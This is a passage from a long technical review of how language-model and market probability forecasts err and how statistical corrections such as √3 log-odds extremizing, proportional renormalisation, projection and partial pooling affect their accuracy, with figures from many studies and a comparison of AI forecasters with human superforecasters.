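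In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) tested models on 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions, giving them only the question. For markets that resolved from mid-2025 onwards, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, better than the 0.216 from always quoting the overall share of Yes results. They describe the forecasts as "hedged" on the evidence that the models made similar errors on the same questions, but overconfident models could also do this.

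The prediction-market tests therefore don't confirm that models generally hedge. *AIA Forecaster* let its models search the news, while Nel gave models only the question and its rules. The two studies also used different models, so we can't tell which difference matters.

Researchers also disagree about the effect of training. *AIA Forecaster* suggests, without testing the idea, that hedging comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers guide training. Nel, who also did not test his explanation, suggests that the same training causes overconfidence, because people may prefer answers that sound sure.

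*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) offers more direct evidence that training can push forecasts to extremes. One model, trained without safeguards against this, put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%. Many were exactly 0 or 1, which the recalibration formula can't correct because their log-odds are infinite. Adding safeguards and training on a larger dataset reduced the problem.

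### Why one correction can't serve both tasks

A slope of 0.5, roughly right for Claude Opus 4.5 on the Kalshi questions, changes a stated probability of 80% to 67%. A slope of √3, intended for hedged forecasts, gives 92%. Using a correction from the wrong setting could therefore be worse than using none.

Another problem is that the intercept means different things in the two tasks. Suppose a model answers "no" to a question about an AI release and says that it is 80% sure. If the model is usually too sure of its answers, an intercept of −0.5 lowers its confidence to 71%, which puts the chance of a release at 29%. If an analyst instead applies the same intercept to the 20% chance of a release that the answer implies, the result is 13%, which makes the model surer of its "no".

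### Answers that do not sum to 1

A model's probabilities for the outcomes in a partition can sum to more than 1, like a bookmaker's inverse odds, if the model is asked about each outcome separately. In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) give the example of a model that knows little about an actor and might put 60% on the actor being born in 1980 and 60% on 1990. They use the term "suggestibility" for a model's tendency to become more confident in a claim when the prompt mentions it.

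The confidence a model states in incompatible answers can add up to far more than 1. Matta and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 1,500 SimpleQA questions, grouped those with the same meaning, and added up the written confidence in the different answers. The total differed from 1 by 5.055 on average. A model that was nearly certain of each of six incompatible answers would produce a total of about 6.

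Totals are closer to 1 when the prompt states the full partition. Li, He and Li used 160 texts, each with three possible labels, and told the models that exactly one label applied. They then asked about each label separately. The results varied with the model and with the way of reading its probabilities:

| Source of the probabilities | Average total |
|---|---|
| Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text | 1.14 |
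| Qwen3.8-27B, token probabilities | 0.71 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, written, sentence-comparison questions | 0.91 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, written, medical questions | 1.22 |

The last two totals follow from the average probability that Qwen gave each label. Unlike a bookmaker's booksum, a model's total can easily be below 1.

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measured inconsistency in actual forecasts. They asked 15 models for the probabilities of 14 overlapping events concerning a stock's return the next day, such as "between −1 and 1" on a standardised scale. Their measure is the profit per unit staked that a bettor could guarantee by trading against the stated probabilities. It equals the smallest number of points the answers would have to move to become consistent.

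In one case, a model assigned a 40.0% probability to a return between −1 and 0, 38.3% to one between 0 and 1, and 81.7% to one between −1 and 1. The last number should be the sum of the other two, but it is 3.3 points higher. Raising the first two by 1.1 points each and lowering the last by 1.1 points would close the gap.

On this measure, the average error was 0.2 points for GPT-OSS-120B, the most consistent model, and 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2. The models' Brier scores differed far less, ranging from 0.197 to 0.216, though the more consistent models tended to be more accurate.

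Irrelevant remarks in the prompt made GPT-OSS-120B less consistent. A note that the user's gut feeling was "around 70%" was among the most harmful, and even a remark about having had coffee that morning had a significant effect. Repeating the question helped little, since 95% of answers were the same all five times. Asking about all 14 events in one prompt removed nearly all the inconsistency. Andrews and Sarkar tried this on only one model, but it is an easy precaution for any question with several outcomes.

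### Why people's probabilities also sum to more than 1

Psychologists found the same pattern in people long before language models existed. In 1994, Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory, in which a judged probability depends on how explicitly someone describes the event, as *The importance of probability interference in social science* (2007) explains. People weigh the support for an event, s(A), against the support for its alternative:

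P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

A person's probabilities for two outcomes sum to 1, but for three they can sum to more. This is because a person judging A compares it with "not A", which may bring to mind less support than B and C would if named. Suppose A, B and C each have a support of 1, but any two of them lumped together have only 1.5. Each outcome then gets a probability of 1/(1 + 1.5), or 40%, and the total is 120%. The excess grows when the outcomes are split more finely, according to *Decision Principles to justify Carnap's Updating Method* (2013).

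Language models match support theory only in part. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) found that models' judgments deviated from the rules of probability in ways that resembled people's. Jev's totals above 1 also fit the theory. But the theory predicts a higher probability for "B or C" than for "not A", and Li, He and Li found the reverse in both models, by 5 to 6 points.

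*Surprisingly Rational* (2012) explains the human pattern by random errors in memory. If a person misremembers each past case with probability d, an event with true frequency p seems to have the frequency

p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d = d + (1 − 2d)p

This pulls every judgment towards 50%. The judgments still sum to 1 for two outcomes, but for n outcomes they sum to 1 + (n − 2)d. In a partition with many outcomes, most have chances below 50%, so the pull raises more judgments than it lowers. Hedging can produce a total above 1 even without a separate tendency to overrate whatever the question mentions.

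### Correcting 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3

Suppose we ask a language model three separate questions, each about the probability that one of three companies will have the top-ranked AI model, and it answers 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. Exactly one of the three companies must win, so the probabilities should sum to 1, but they sum to 1.2.

| Correction | Assumption about the error | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | Same factor for every answer | 41.7% | 33.3% | 25.0% |
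| Additive | Same number of points for every answer | 43.3% | 33.3% | 23.3% |
| Undoing a pull towards 50% | Random error with d = 0.2 | 50.0% | 33.3% | 16.7% |

Wang and Stengel-Eskin justify the proportional correction by assuming that a model's suggestibility multiplies its confidence in related claims by about the same factor, because the model has the same limited knowledge about all of them. Dividing each confidence by their total then removes the factor. They do this only when the total is above 1, because their list of rival answers may not include the right one.

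The additive correction makes the largest change to any answer as small as possible, here 6.7 points. This follows from the mathematics and is not evidence about how models err. Li, He and Li's results suggest that Jev, at least, does not make an equal error in every answer. Its probabilities for a statement and its negation added up to 1.13 on average when it was unsure, but only 1.01 when it was most confident.

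The additive correction can produce negative probabilities, and it also raises small probabilities too much when the total is too low. If three answers sum to 0.71, it raises an answer of 1% to about 11%, while the proportional correction raises it to 1.4%. The proportional correction is the safer default, but it may leave hedged answers too close together. In the table, undoing a pull towards 50% makes company A three times as likely as C, compared with 1.7 times under the proportional correction. Choosing between these last two methods requires questions whose outcomes are known.

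The conversion formulas for bookmakers' odds could also make these numbers sum to 1, but the reasoning behind them doesn't apply. Shin's formula would give 43%, 33% and 24% by attributing the excess to insiders placing 10% of the bets, but there are no bets here. Competition between bookmakers can't justify the proportional method here either. A bookmaker sells bets at its quoted prices but doesn't have to buy them back, so it makes money from a booksum of 1.2. A stated probability, however, is supposed to be a fair price for both buyer and seller. If someone sold the model all three bets at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, they would collect 1.20 and pay out 1, and the model would lose 0.20.

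### Words such as "unlikely"

Models often express a chance in words, and converting those words into numbers can add another error. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (August 2026), Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic asked 19 models to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of 11 such expressions. They compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people.

The models ranked the words in the same order as people did but generally gave them higher numbers. The largest gap was for "possible", at about 51 for models and 37 for people. People disagree about that word, with some putting it near zero and others near 50. The models' numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" summed to about 96 and people's to 85, so the models were on average about five points higher per word.

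A reader who sees "unlikely" in a model's forecast may therefore assume a lower probability than the model assigns to the word. The gap was about two points larger for negative words than for positive ones, but this difference could be due to chance. It was not significant when the models had to explain their answers.

Petridis and colleagues also asked models to turn a number into a word and, in a separate query, to turn that word back into a number. GPT-5.5's second number was within 4.5 points of the original on average. Four smaller models were off by 26 to 28 points, a larger error than always answering 50 would give. Context can also change the number a model assigns to a word. Petridis and colleagues cite a study by Belem and colleagues in which models gave the same word a higher number when it described a statement they rated as true. An analyst who wants a probability should therefore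 ask the model for a number directly.

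## Trials of statistical correction on language-model forecasts

Language models' stated probabilities err in different directions in different tests, so finding out whether a correction helps requires scoring a set of forecasts before and after applying it. AIA Labs, a research group at the hedge fund Bridgewater, has published two trials of a correction that multiplies each forecast's log-odds by √3. The correction made the forecasts more accurate in the 2025 trial and slightly less accurate in the 2026 trial.

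### Where √3 comes from

The multiplier comes from research on combining forecasts. *Two reasons to make aggregated probability forecasts more extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why averaged forecasts tend to be too close to 50%.

One reason averaged forecasts can be too close to 50% is that probabilities stop at 0 and 1, so random errors don't cancel out when probabilities are averaged. Suppose an event has a 90% chance, which is a log-odds of 2.20, and two forecasters' log-odds are off by 1.5 in opposite directions. Their forecasts are 98% and 67%, which average to 82%. Averaging their log-odds instead would give 90%.

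The other reason is that forecasters have different evidence. Suppose two people start from 50%, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that makes the odds four times as high. Both say 80%, so the average is also 80%. Someone who had both pieces would multiply the odds by 16 and say 94%, the same result as doubling the log-odds of the average. If the two people had found the same piece of evidence, the average would need no correction.

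In general, if everyone starts from a probability of p₀, the combined forecast is

logit p* = logit p₀ + d · (average log-odds − logit p₀)

Here d is 1 if all forecasters have the same evidence and equals the number of forecasters if their evidence is entirely separate. *AIA Forecaster* takes its value of √3, about 1.73, from a 2022 paper by Neyman and Roughgarden on combining forecasts whose evidence overlaps.

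With only one forecaster, d is 1, so this theory gives no reason to extremize a single forecast. Under the theory, forecasts should also move away from p₀, whereas AIA Labs' correction moves them away from 50%. These can be opposite directions when an event seems unlikely at first. Suppose p₀ is 20% and two forecasters have separate evidence that doubles the odds. Each says 33%, and someone with all the evidence would say 50%. Multiplying the log-odds of 33% by √3 lowers the forecast to 23% instead of raising it. This could easily happen with an AI milestone that most people consider unlikely.

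### A gain on averaged forecasts

In the 2025 trial, several copies of a language model (OpenAI's o3 unless stated otherwise) searched the news separately, and each gave a probability. The questions dated from July 2024 and came from ForecastBench, a benchmark of yes/no questions based on prediction markets and on public data such as share prices. The Brier score was 0.1140 without correction. The table shows the score after each correction.

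| Correction | Fixed multiplier of √3 | Fitted on the same benchmark | Fitted on another benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Log-odds extremizing | 0.1085 | | |
| Isotonic regression | | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Least squares | | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

The first column uses no past results. In the second, the correction for each question is estimated from the outcomes of all the other questions. This may make the fitted methods look better than they are, because ForecastBench can ask about the same share price on several dates, and leaving out one question still leaves its near-duplicates in the data used to estimate the correction. For the third column, AIA Labs estimated the corrections from an older set of questions that Halawi and colleagues published in 2024.

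Platt scaling and log-odds extremizing use the same multiplier in the first column, but Platt scaling corrects the average of the probabilities, while log-odds extremizing corrects the average of the log-odds. Their scores differ only slightly. Least squares fits a straight line to the outcomes, so it can't stretch the middle of the range more than the ends.

Fitting on another benchmark cut Platt scaling's gain from 0.0069 to 0.0036 and removed most of the gain from isotonic regression. The fixed multiplier did better than any correction fitted on another benchmark. It came within 0.0005 of Platt scaling fitted on the same benchmark, although the best multiplier for these forecasts was 2.27.

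Most of the gain came from forecasts of 20–40% and 60–80%. The multiplier raises 70% to 81% but 51% only to 52%, and correct forecasts near 0% or 100% have little room to improve. The multiplier makes forecasts on the wrong side of 50% worse.

Superforecasters' median forecasts scored 0.1110 on the same questions, which is better than the system's uncorrected score but worse than its corrected one. The gap between the superforecasters and the corrected system could be due to chance. For a fairer comparison, AIA Labs also corrected the superforecasters' medians. The best multiplier for them was 1.72, very close to the system's √3, and the system still scored better. Since the superforecasters' medians needed nearly the same correction, hedging by language models may not be the main reason the correction worked.

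### A loss on single forecasts

In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) applied the same multiplier to forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which could search for news published before each question's release. Their test set had 243 ForecastBench questions from prediction markets and 1,344 from datasets, all released between 10 May and 5 July 2026. They scored the two groups separately and averaged the results, so each market question counted about 5.5 times as much as a dataset question.

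They also measured whether forecasts on related questions agreed. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the related questions, which gave each original question a cluster of about seven, including itself. Yuan and colleagues used three measures of inconsistency:

- The negation error compares a question with its opposite. It is the squared gap between the sum of the two probabilities and 1.
- The partition error is the squared gap between 1 and the total for a partition of three or more outcomes.
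- The nesting error applies when one event implies another, as winning an election by five points implies winning it by one. It is the average amount by which the narrower event's probability exceeds the broader one's.

| Treatment of the forecasts | Brier score | Change | Negation error | Partition error | Nesting error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1517 | | 0.047 | 0.224 | 0.019 |
| Log-odds multiplied by √3 | 0.1542 | +1.7% | 0.076 | 0.213 | 0.020 |
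| Projection onto consistent values | 0.1474 | −2.8% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 asked to reconcile them | 0.1577 | +4.0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of ten runs | 0.1417 | −6.6% | 0.011 | 0.176 | 0.009 |
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | 0.1375 | −9.3% | 0.005 | 0.022 | 0.003 |

Before correction, the negation error corresponds to a typical gap of 22 percentage points between 1 and the sum of the probabilities for an event and its opposite. The multiplier increased this error by 61%. For example, if a model gives an event 70% and its opposite 50%, the correction raises the sum from 1.20 to 1.31. The partition error fell by 5%, because most outcomes in a partition have probabilities below 50% and the multiplier lowers them. For three outcomes at 40% each, it lowers the sum from 1.20 to 0.99. But the multiplier also moves the sum away from 1 in partitions that were already consistent.

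A correction improves the expected Brier score only if the true frequency is closer to the corrected forecast than to the original. The loss in accuracy therefore doesn't mean that GPT-5.1 was overconfident.

| Forecast | After multiplying by √3 | Frequency needed for an improvement | Slope this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 67% | above 63% | 1.36 |
| 70% | 81% | above 76% | 1.34 |
| 80% | 92% | above 86% | 1.30 |
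| 90% | 98% | above 94% | 1.25 |

If the forecasts had no upward or downward shift, multiplying by √3 would help only where their true slope was above about 1.3. It would worsen forecasts with a slope of 1.2, even though those are too close to 50%. The result for GPT-5.1 suggests a slope below about 1.3, and possibly below 1. This is uncertain because Yuan and colleagues tested each treatment against their own method, not against the uncorrected forecasts, and a loss of 1.7% could be due to chance.

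### Making related forecasts agree

Projection adjusts a cluster's forecasts to satisfy all the rules while keeping the total squared change as small as possible. For example, suppose a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. The second can't be more likely than the first, so projection moves both to 45%. If a cluster is a single partition, projection subtracts the same amount from every probability unless one would become negative, so it is the same as the additive method for bookmakers' odds.

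Projection can't increase the total squared error of a cluster, because the actual outcomes always satisfy the rules and moving to the nearest consistent point never takes the forecasts further from any other consistent point. Projection can still make an individual forecast worse. If the candidate in the example loses, the first forecast's squared error rises from 0.16 to 0.20, while the second's falls by slightly more. Yuan and colleagues scored only the original question in each cluster, so this guarantee doesn't apply to their result.

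The gain of 2.8% may be small because projection weights every forecast equally. GPT-5.1 forecast the opposite questions less accurately than the originals (Brier scores of 0.176 and 0.152), even though they concern the same events. Averaging a good forecast with a worse one can remove some noise, but it also adds the worse one's errors.

Yuan and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to revise GPT-5.1's forecasts after reading all the questions in a cluster, along with GPT-5.1's probabilities and reasoning for each. They rewarded the model for accuracy, consistency and staying close to the original forecasts. Its revisions lowered the Brier score by an average of 9.3% over three training runs.

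Further tests removed one part of the method at a time. Without the written reasoning, the gain fell to 2.7%, about the same as the gain from projection. But when the model was given ten runs of the same question instead of related questions, the gain was still 8.9%, and without the training reward for consistency it was 9.7%. The reasoning therefore accounts for most of the improvement in accuracy, and consistency adds little. The method's lead over a plain average of ten runs could also be due to chance (p = 0.21). Someone who wants one good probability could average several runs, which requires no training. The trained model is more useful for producing many related probabilities that agree with each other.

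### Why the trials disagree

| | 2025 trial | 2026 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Model | o3 | GPT-5.1 |
| Forecast corrected | Average of several runs | One run |
| Questions | July 2024 | May to July 2026 |
| Best multiplier | 2.27 | Not reported |
| Effect of √3 on the Brier score | −5.6% | +1.7% |

The researchers did not refit the multiplier before using it in either trial. This did little harm in 2025, when √3 happened to be below the best value. No one has published the best value for GPT-5.1, but there are hints that it is close to 1. The trained model without access to the reasoning could have learned to stretch or shrink the probabilities, but it gained only 2.7%, some of which may have come from comparing related questions. A correction in the opposite direction to the multiplier, which pulled every forecast towards the average of its cluster, improved the score by 0.9% in one version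 and worsened it by 2.3% in another.

Averaging the forecasts before correcting them is the explanation with the best theoretical support. Yuan and colleagues describe the corrected forecasts as averages in one appendix, but their starting Brier score of 0.1517 is that of a single run. The ten-run average scored 0.1417. That gap implies that runs on the same question typically differ from their mean by about 10 percentage points.

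Noise of this size can make the multiplier harm individual runs even when it improves their average. Suppose an event has a 77% chance, and two runs of a model give it 60% and 80%. Their average is 70%, which a multiplier of √3 changes to 81%, closer to 77%. Applying the multiplier to each run separately gives 67% and 92%. The first improves, but the second gets much worse, and the mean squared distance from 77% rises from 0.0149 to 0.0159.

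The questions may matter too. On the 2024 questions, the median human forecasts also needed a multiplier of about 1.7, though a median is also a kind of average. Leaked information is another possible explanation. AIA Labs estimated that 1.65% of its search results revealed information from after the forecast date. Leaks tend to put forecasts on the correct side of 50%, where extremizing helps. Yuan and colleagues also relied on a search provider's date filters, so leaks may have affected their forecasts too.

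GPT-5.1 and o3 may hedge to different degrees. The prompt for GPT-5.1 warned that scoring would penalize overconfidence, which should have encouraged hedging and made the multiplier more useful, not less.

The published results can't separate these explanations, because the model, the questions and the averaging all changed together. Yuan and colleagues already have ten runs of every question, so they could test the averaging explanation by applying √3 to the ten-run means. Fitting the multiplier to both single runs and averages would show how much of the loss came from using the wrong constant. So far, the evidence for √3 comes only from averaged forecasts on one set of questions.

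### Correction compared with training

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, from October 2026, fitted both the slope and the intercept of its correction to settled outcomes. Models read up to 16 experimental results and gave the probability that a related hypothesis was true. There were 2,000 test cases in each of three fields, which covered drugs' effects on genes in cancer cells, which genes those cells need to survive, and links between genetic variants and human traits. The researchers estimated the correction from half of each field's cases and applied it to the other half, then swapped the halves.

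| Model | Brier score as stated | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, answering directly | 0.334 | 0.232 |
| Qwen3, reasoning first | 0.297 | 0.215 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.288 | 0.206 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.200 |
| Ibis0, answering directly | 0.193 | 0.192 |
| Ibis0, reasoning first | 0.207 | 0.206 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 | 0.171 |

Ibis0 is Qwen3 after further training on 32,000 cases from each field. The correction lowered the Brier score by 0.077 to 0.102 for the four models without further training, and by at most 0.007 for the three with it.

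Before the correction, all the untrained models scored worse than a constant forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25. Their probabilities were generally too low. The researchers had chosen the cases so that exactly half of the hypotheses were true, but lower probabilities might be reasonable in ordinary research, where fewer hypotheses may be true. Much of the gain may therefore come from an intercept that adjusts for this difference in the share of true hypotheses. The same intercept would be wrong for cases with a different share. A fixed multiplier without an intercept would have pushed most of these low probabilities even lower.

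The correction's effect also varied by field within a single model. It lowered Claude Opus 5's Brier score by about 0.114 in each of the two cancer-cell fields but by only 0.005 for genetic variants, where the stated probabilities were already close to the observed frequencies.

On this evidence, training on the task removes most of the need for correction, although some kinds of training leave more to correct than others. The classifier, which outputs a number directly instead of writing one, had the best Brier score, but its probabilities were off by 6.6 percentage points on average before correction. The other two versions of Ibis0, whose training rewarded a good Brier score, were off by about 3 points.

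Unlike correction, training also makes a model better at ranking true hypotheses above false ones. Given a random true hypothesis and a random false one, the classifier gives the true one the higher probability 82% of the time, compared with 75% for Claude Opus 5. Correction barely changes this figure because it keeps forecasts in the same order. After correction, GPT-5.6-sol was about as well calibrated as the trained models but still had a worse Brier score than two of the three.

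Correction and training both need outcomes from the same kind of question, but training needs many more. When the researchers trained the classifier on two fields and tested it on the third, its Brier score was between 0.234 and 0.299, and in two of the three cases it did worse than a constant forecast of 50%. Nobody has 32,000 settled questions about AI milestones, so a model can't learn to forecast them this way, and it is more realistic to fit the two parameters of a correction.

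### AI forecasters against people

The best language-model forecasts are now about as accurate as those of the best human forecasters. In the summer 2026 round of FutureEval, a tournament series run by Metaculus, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for this difference, so the result is effectively a tie. The bots had trailed by 1.25 points in the spring, and by 8.9 to 20 points in the four tournaments from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025.

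Individual professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten. Adding more bots to the team did not help. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, so averaging forecasts helps only when the individual forecasts are good.

A bot's score depends on its model, the quality of its research and any correction to its forecasts, so the tournament results don't show how much recalibration contributes.

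Other comparisons also put AI systems and people close together. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters on ForecastBench by July 2026, and that the best system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets. That month, forecasters on Metaculus gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the site's summer Cup, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. AI systems took the top two places, AFP reported in October in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

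These contests mostly ask about events within a few months. Astral Codex Ten points out that there is much less evidence on how AI forecasters handle unusual, long-term questions, and gives an example about AI. One company's system gave a 1% chance of a treaty between the US and China to slow AI development, with cryptographic checks on data centres, and another's gave 2.2%. Averaging their log-odds gives 1.5%. Multiplying the averaged log-odds by √3 would lower the probability to 0.07%, or about 1 in 1,400. Testing such a change would take a long record, because even if events like this happened 1.5% of the time, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in 200 questions.

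## Moving a fitted correction to a new kind of question

Most settled bets concern sports, politics and other established subjects, so the easiest way to correct a quote on AI would be to use a slope and intercept fitted to one of those subjects. This works only if AI quotes err in the same direction and by a similar amount as quotes on that subject.

Quotes on unsettled questions can't show whether a correction fitted to one subject works on another. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove this with a simple case in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*. Suppose every question in a new subject has the same quote, and the events happen 25% of the time in one possible world and 75% in another. The quotes are the same in both worlds, so any correction based on them gives the same probability in both. A corrected value of 50% is off by 25 points either way, and any other value is further off in one of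 the worlds. Telling the two worlds apart requires settled questions from the new subject or an assumption about how it resembles the old one.

### Borrowed corrections in practice

Afrin and Shihab also ran a direct test with language models that grade other models' answers. Eight small models stated the probability that an answer was correct on eight kinds of task, including school mathematics, computer code and summaries. The researchers fitted corrections on 24 questions from one task and scored them on 24 questions from another, for 448 transfers in all. They compared these transferred corrections with corrections fitted on 16 questions from the new task.

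| Correction | Fitted on | Change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope only | Another task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Slope and intercept | Another task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Slope only | The seven other tasks together | −0.163 | 17% |
| Slope only | 16 questions from the new task | −0.171 | 9% |
| Slope and intercept | 16 questions from the new task | −0.136 | 12% |

The slope carried over to new tasks better than the intercept. An intercept fitted on an easy task raises probabilities on a hard one, where it should lower them. But part of the difference comes from the small samples, since a fifth of the two-parameter fits on other tasks produced a slope near zero, which gives every answer almost the same probability.

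The borrowed slopes helped largely because the original probabilities were so bad. Their mean Brier score was 0.414, far worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%, so almost any shift towards 50% improved them. Four stronger models started at 0.299, and a borrowed slope and intercept worsened their scores by 0.018 on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at 0.232, and the borrowed correction worsened its score by 0.052, while a correction fitted on 16 questions from the new task improved it by 0.052. That is only one model, but it suggests that a borrowed correction could also worsen exchange prices, which usually start much closer to the truth.

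A similar base rate is not enough to make a transfer safe. When a correction fitted on one task was applied to another, the harm it did had a correlation of only 0.25 with the difference between the tasks' shares of correct answers. The correlation was 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers, and neither correlation was clearly different from zero.

A correction can also transfer in only one direction. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that corrections fitted on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, improved confidence on a harder version called GSMHard, but corrections fitted on GSMHard generally made confidence on GSM8K worse. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) offers a partial explanation. It found that corrections fitted on one set of questions did nearly as well on another set as corrections fitted there, when both sets had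 a similar gap between confidence and accuracy. An analyst doesn't know the size or direction of that gap for AI milestones.

### Le's test on subjects left out

The closest test on exchange prices comes from Le, who estimated a slope for each of 216 combinations of subject, horizon and trade size on Kalshi. He modelled these slopes as a sum of effects for the three factors and some of their interactions. When he left out one combination at a time and predicted its slope from the rest, the model had an R² of 0.715.

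That test is easier than it sounds because the model can still learn from other slopes in the same subject. If the missing slope is for large political trades a week ahead, for example, the model has 35 other political slopes. When Le left out a whole subject, the predictions were poor, though he doesn't report a figure. Without any results from a subject, the model can only predict the average slope of the other subjects at the same horizon.

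AI is like a subject left out of the data used to fit the correction. In the Polymarket data, Le grouped technology launches with celebrity events and internet memes under "Other", and excluded that category from the comparison of subjects.

The spread of slopes across subjects indicates how wrong a borrowed slope could be. *Clustered flexible calibration plots for binary outcomes using random effects modeling* recommends a prediction interval for a new group, such as a hospital that took no part in the original study. The same approach works for Le's six Kalshi slopes at horizons of more than a month, which range from 0.96 to 1.74, with a mean of 1.39 and a standard deviation of 0.30. If a seventh subject comes from the same bell-shaped distribution, its slope has a 95% chance of lying between about 0.55 and 2.24. That interval includes slopes that would mean prices are much too extreme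 and slopes that would mean they are much too close to 50%. Some of the spread is estimation error, so the true slopes may differ less.

### How many settled questions a slope takes

The alternative is to fit a correction on AI questions alone. A question at 50% gives no information about the slope, because every slope leaves 50% unchanged. A question at 0.1% gives very little, because the event almost never happens. If quotes are calibrated, a question at price p contributes p(1 − p)(logit p)² to the information about the slope, which is highest near 8% and 92%. The average over prices spread evenly from 0 to 1 is 0.215, so the standard error for n independent questions is

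1 / √(0.215n) = 2.16 / √n

Reducing the slope's standard error to 0.15 takes about 207 settled questions. The 95% interval would then extend about 0.3 on either side of the estimate, just enough to distinguish a slope of 1.3 from a slope of 1, which would mean no bias.

A narrower range of prices raises the number considerably.

| Prices spread evenly between | Questions for a standard error of 0.15 |
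|---|---|
| 0% and 100% | 207 |
| 30% and 70% | about 860 |
| 2% and 30% | about 1,100 |

The last row is the most relevant to bets on distant milestones. If all the quotes are low, a slope below 1 and a positive intercept both raise them, so their effects are hard to separate. Getting the same standard error would take about 350 questions if the slope were fixed at 1 and only the intercept estimated.

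Medical researchers face the same problem when they check a risk model on new patients. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 studies of a perfectly calibrated model, each with 100 patients. Across these studies, the estimated frequency among patients with a predicted risk of 90% ranged from about 60% to 100%. In one example, they aim for a 95% interval for the slope that is 0.3 wide. Achieving that width with evenly spread prices would take about 790 questions.

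*Winning by Peeking* (2026), a paper from a forecasting project, concludes that its 178 Polymarket markets fit the usual favourite–longshot bias but are too few to establish it. Only 12% of the 33 contracts priced between 20 and 30 cents resolved Yes, but this was the largest gap in ten price bands and only 1.7 standard errors from calibration.

Sixteen questions were enough in Afrin and Shihab's test only because the errors were enormous. With evenly spread quotes, a slope fitted to 16 questions has a standard error of about 0.54. A fit that imprecise can improve a model that is nearly certain of wrong answers, but it can't distinguish a slope of 1.1 from one of 1.7.

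### Questions that share a cause

These numbers assume that each outcome is independent, and AI outcomes often aren't. One strong model can settle a leaderboard contract, a release contract and several benchmark contracts at once. If questions come in equal groups of m and any two in a group have a correlation of ρ, then n questions are worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Take 300 questions in 10 groups of 30, with a correlation of 0.3. The divisor is 1 + 29 × 0.3, or 9.7, so the 300 questions are worth about 31. The standard error of the slope rises from 0.12 to 0.39. An estimate of 1.3 would then be compatible with anything from about 0.5 to 2.1.

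Adding questions to the same 10 groups barely helps, because no number of them can provide more information than 10/0.3, or about 33, independent questions. Matching 207 independent questions would take 67 groups of 30, or one question from each of 207 unrelated events.

This calculation assumes a correlation of 0.3 between the questions' contributions to the slope estimate. If each group had quotes across the whole range, a surprise that made every milestone in the group more likely would mostly affect the intercept. The slope would then be more precise than this calculation suggests, but the intercept, which matters most for a general underestimate of progress, would not.

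In Le's exchange records, the standard errors of the slopes were about 50 times larger when he allowed for trades on the same event sharing an outcome than when he treated every trade as independent. Since precision grows with the square root of the sample size, about 2,500 trades carried as much information as one independent trade. Kalshi's 4.9 million political trades came from 6,609 contracts, which Le grouped into only 850 events. About half the variation in his 216 slopes was estimation noise. Heavy trading in a few AI contracts therefore provides little evidence about how to correct the next one.

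### Partial pooling

Partial pooling is a compromise between borrowing a general correction and fitting a separate one. It pulls a small group's estimate towards the average of all groups, and the pull weakens as the group's own record grows. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses it for language models that grade essays and other work. Five human-scored examples for one set of grading criteria barely constrain the slope, but examples from other criteria narrow it down.

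Suppose the true slopes of different subjects vary around a general slope with a standard deviation of τ. The best weight for a subject's own estimate is τ² / (τ² + s²), where s is the estimate's standard error, and the general slope gets the rest. With s = 2.16/√n, this becomes

weight = n / (n + 4.65/τ²)

If τ is 0.30, as in Le's six long-horizon slopes, the constant 4.65/τ² is about 52, so a subject's own record counts as much as the general slope once it has about 52 independent questions. But in Le's partial-pooling model, which allows for estimation noise, the political offset (the amount by which political slopes exceed the average) falls from 0.156 to 0.107. The variation between subjects in that model corresponds to a τ of roughly 0.13, which would raise the constant to nearly 300.

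For example, suppose 30 independent AI questions give a slope of 0.8 and the general slope is 1.4. With a constant of 50, the AI estimate gets a weight of 30/80 and the pooled slope is 1.18. With a constant of 300, the AI results hardly matter and the pooled slope is 1.35.

Partial pooling also assumes that AI resembles the other subjects, apart from ordinary variation. If forecasters underestimate AI progress in a way that has no counterpart in sports or politics, pooling will understate the error. The general intercept is likely to be near zero, because in most subjects Yes has no consistent meaning. An AI intercept of +1 estimated from 40 questions would then shrink to +0.44 with a constant of 50.

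### Two forecasting systems that pool

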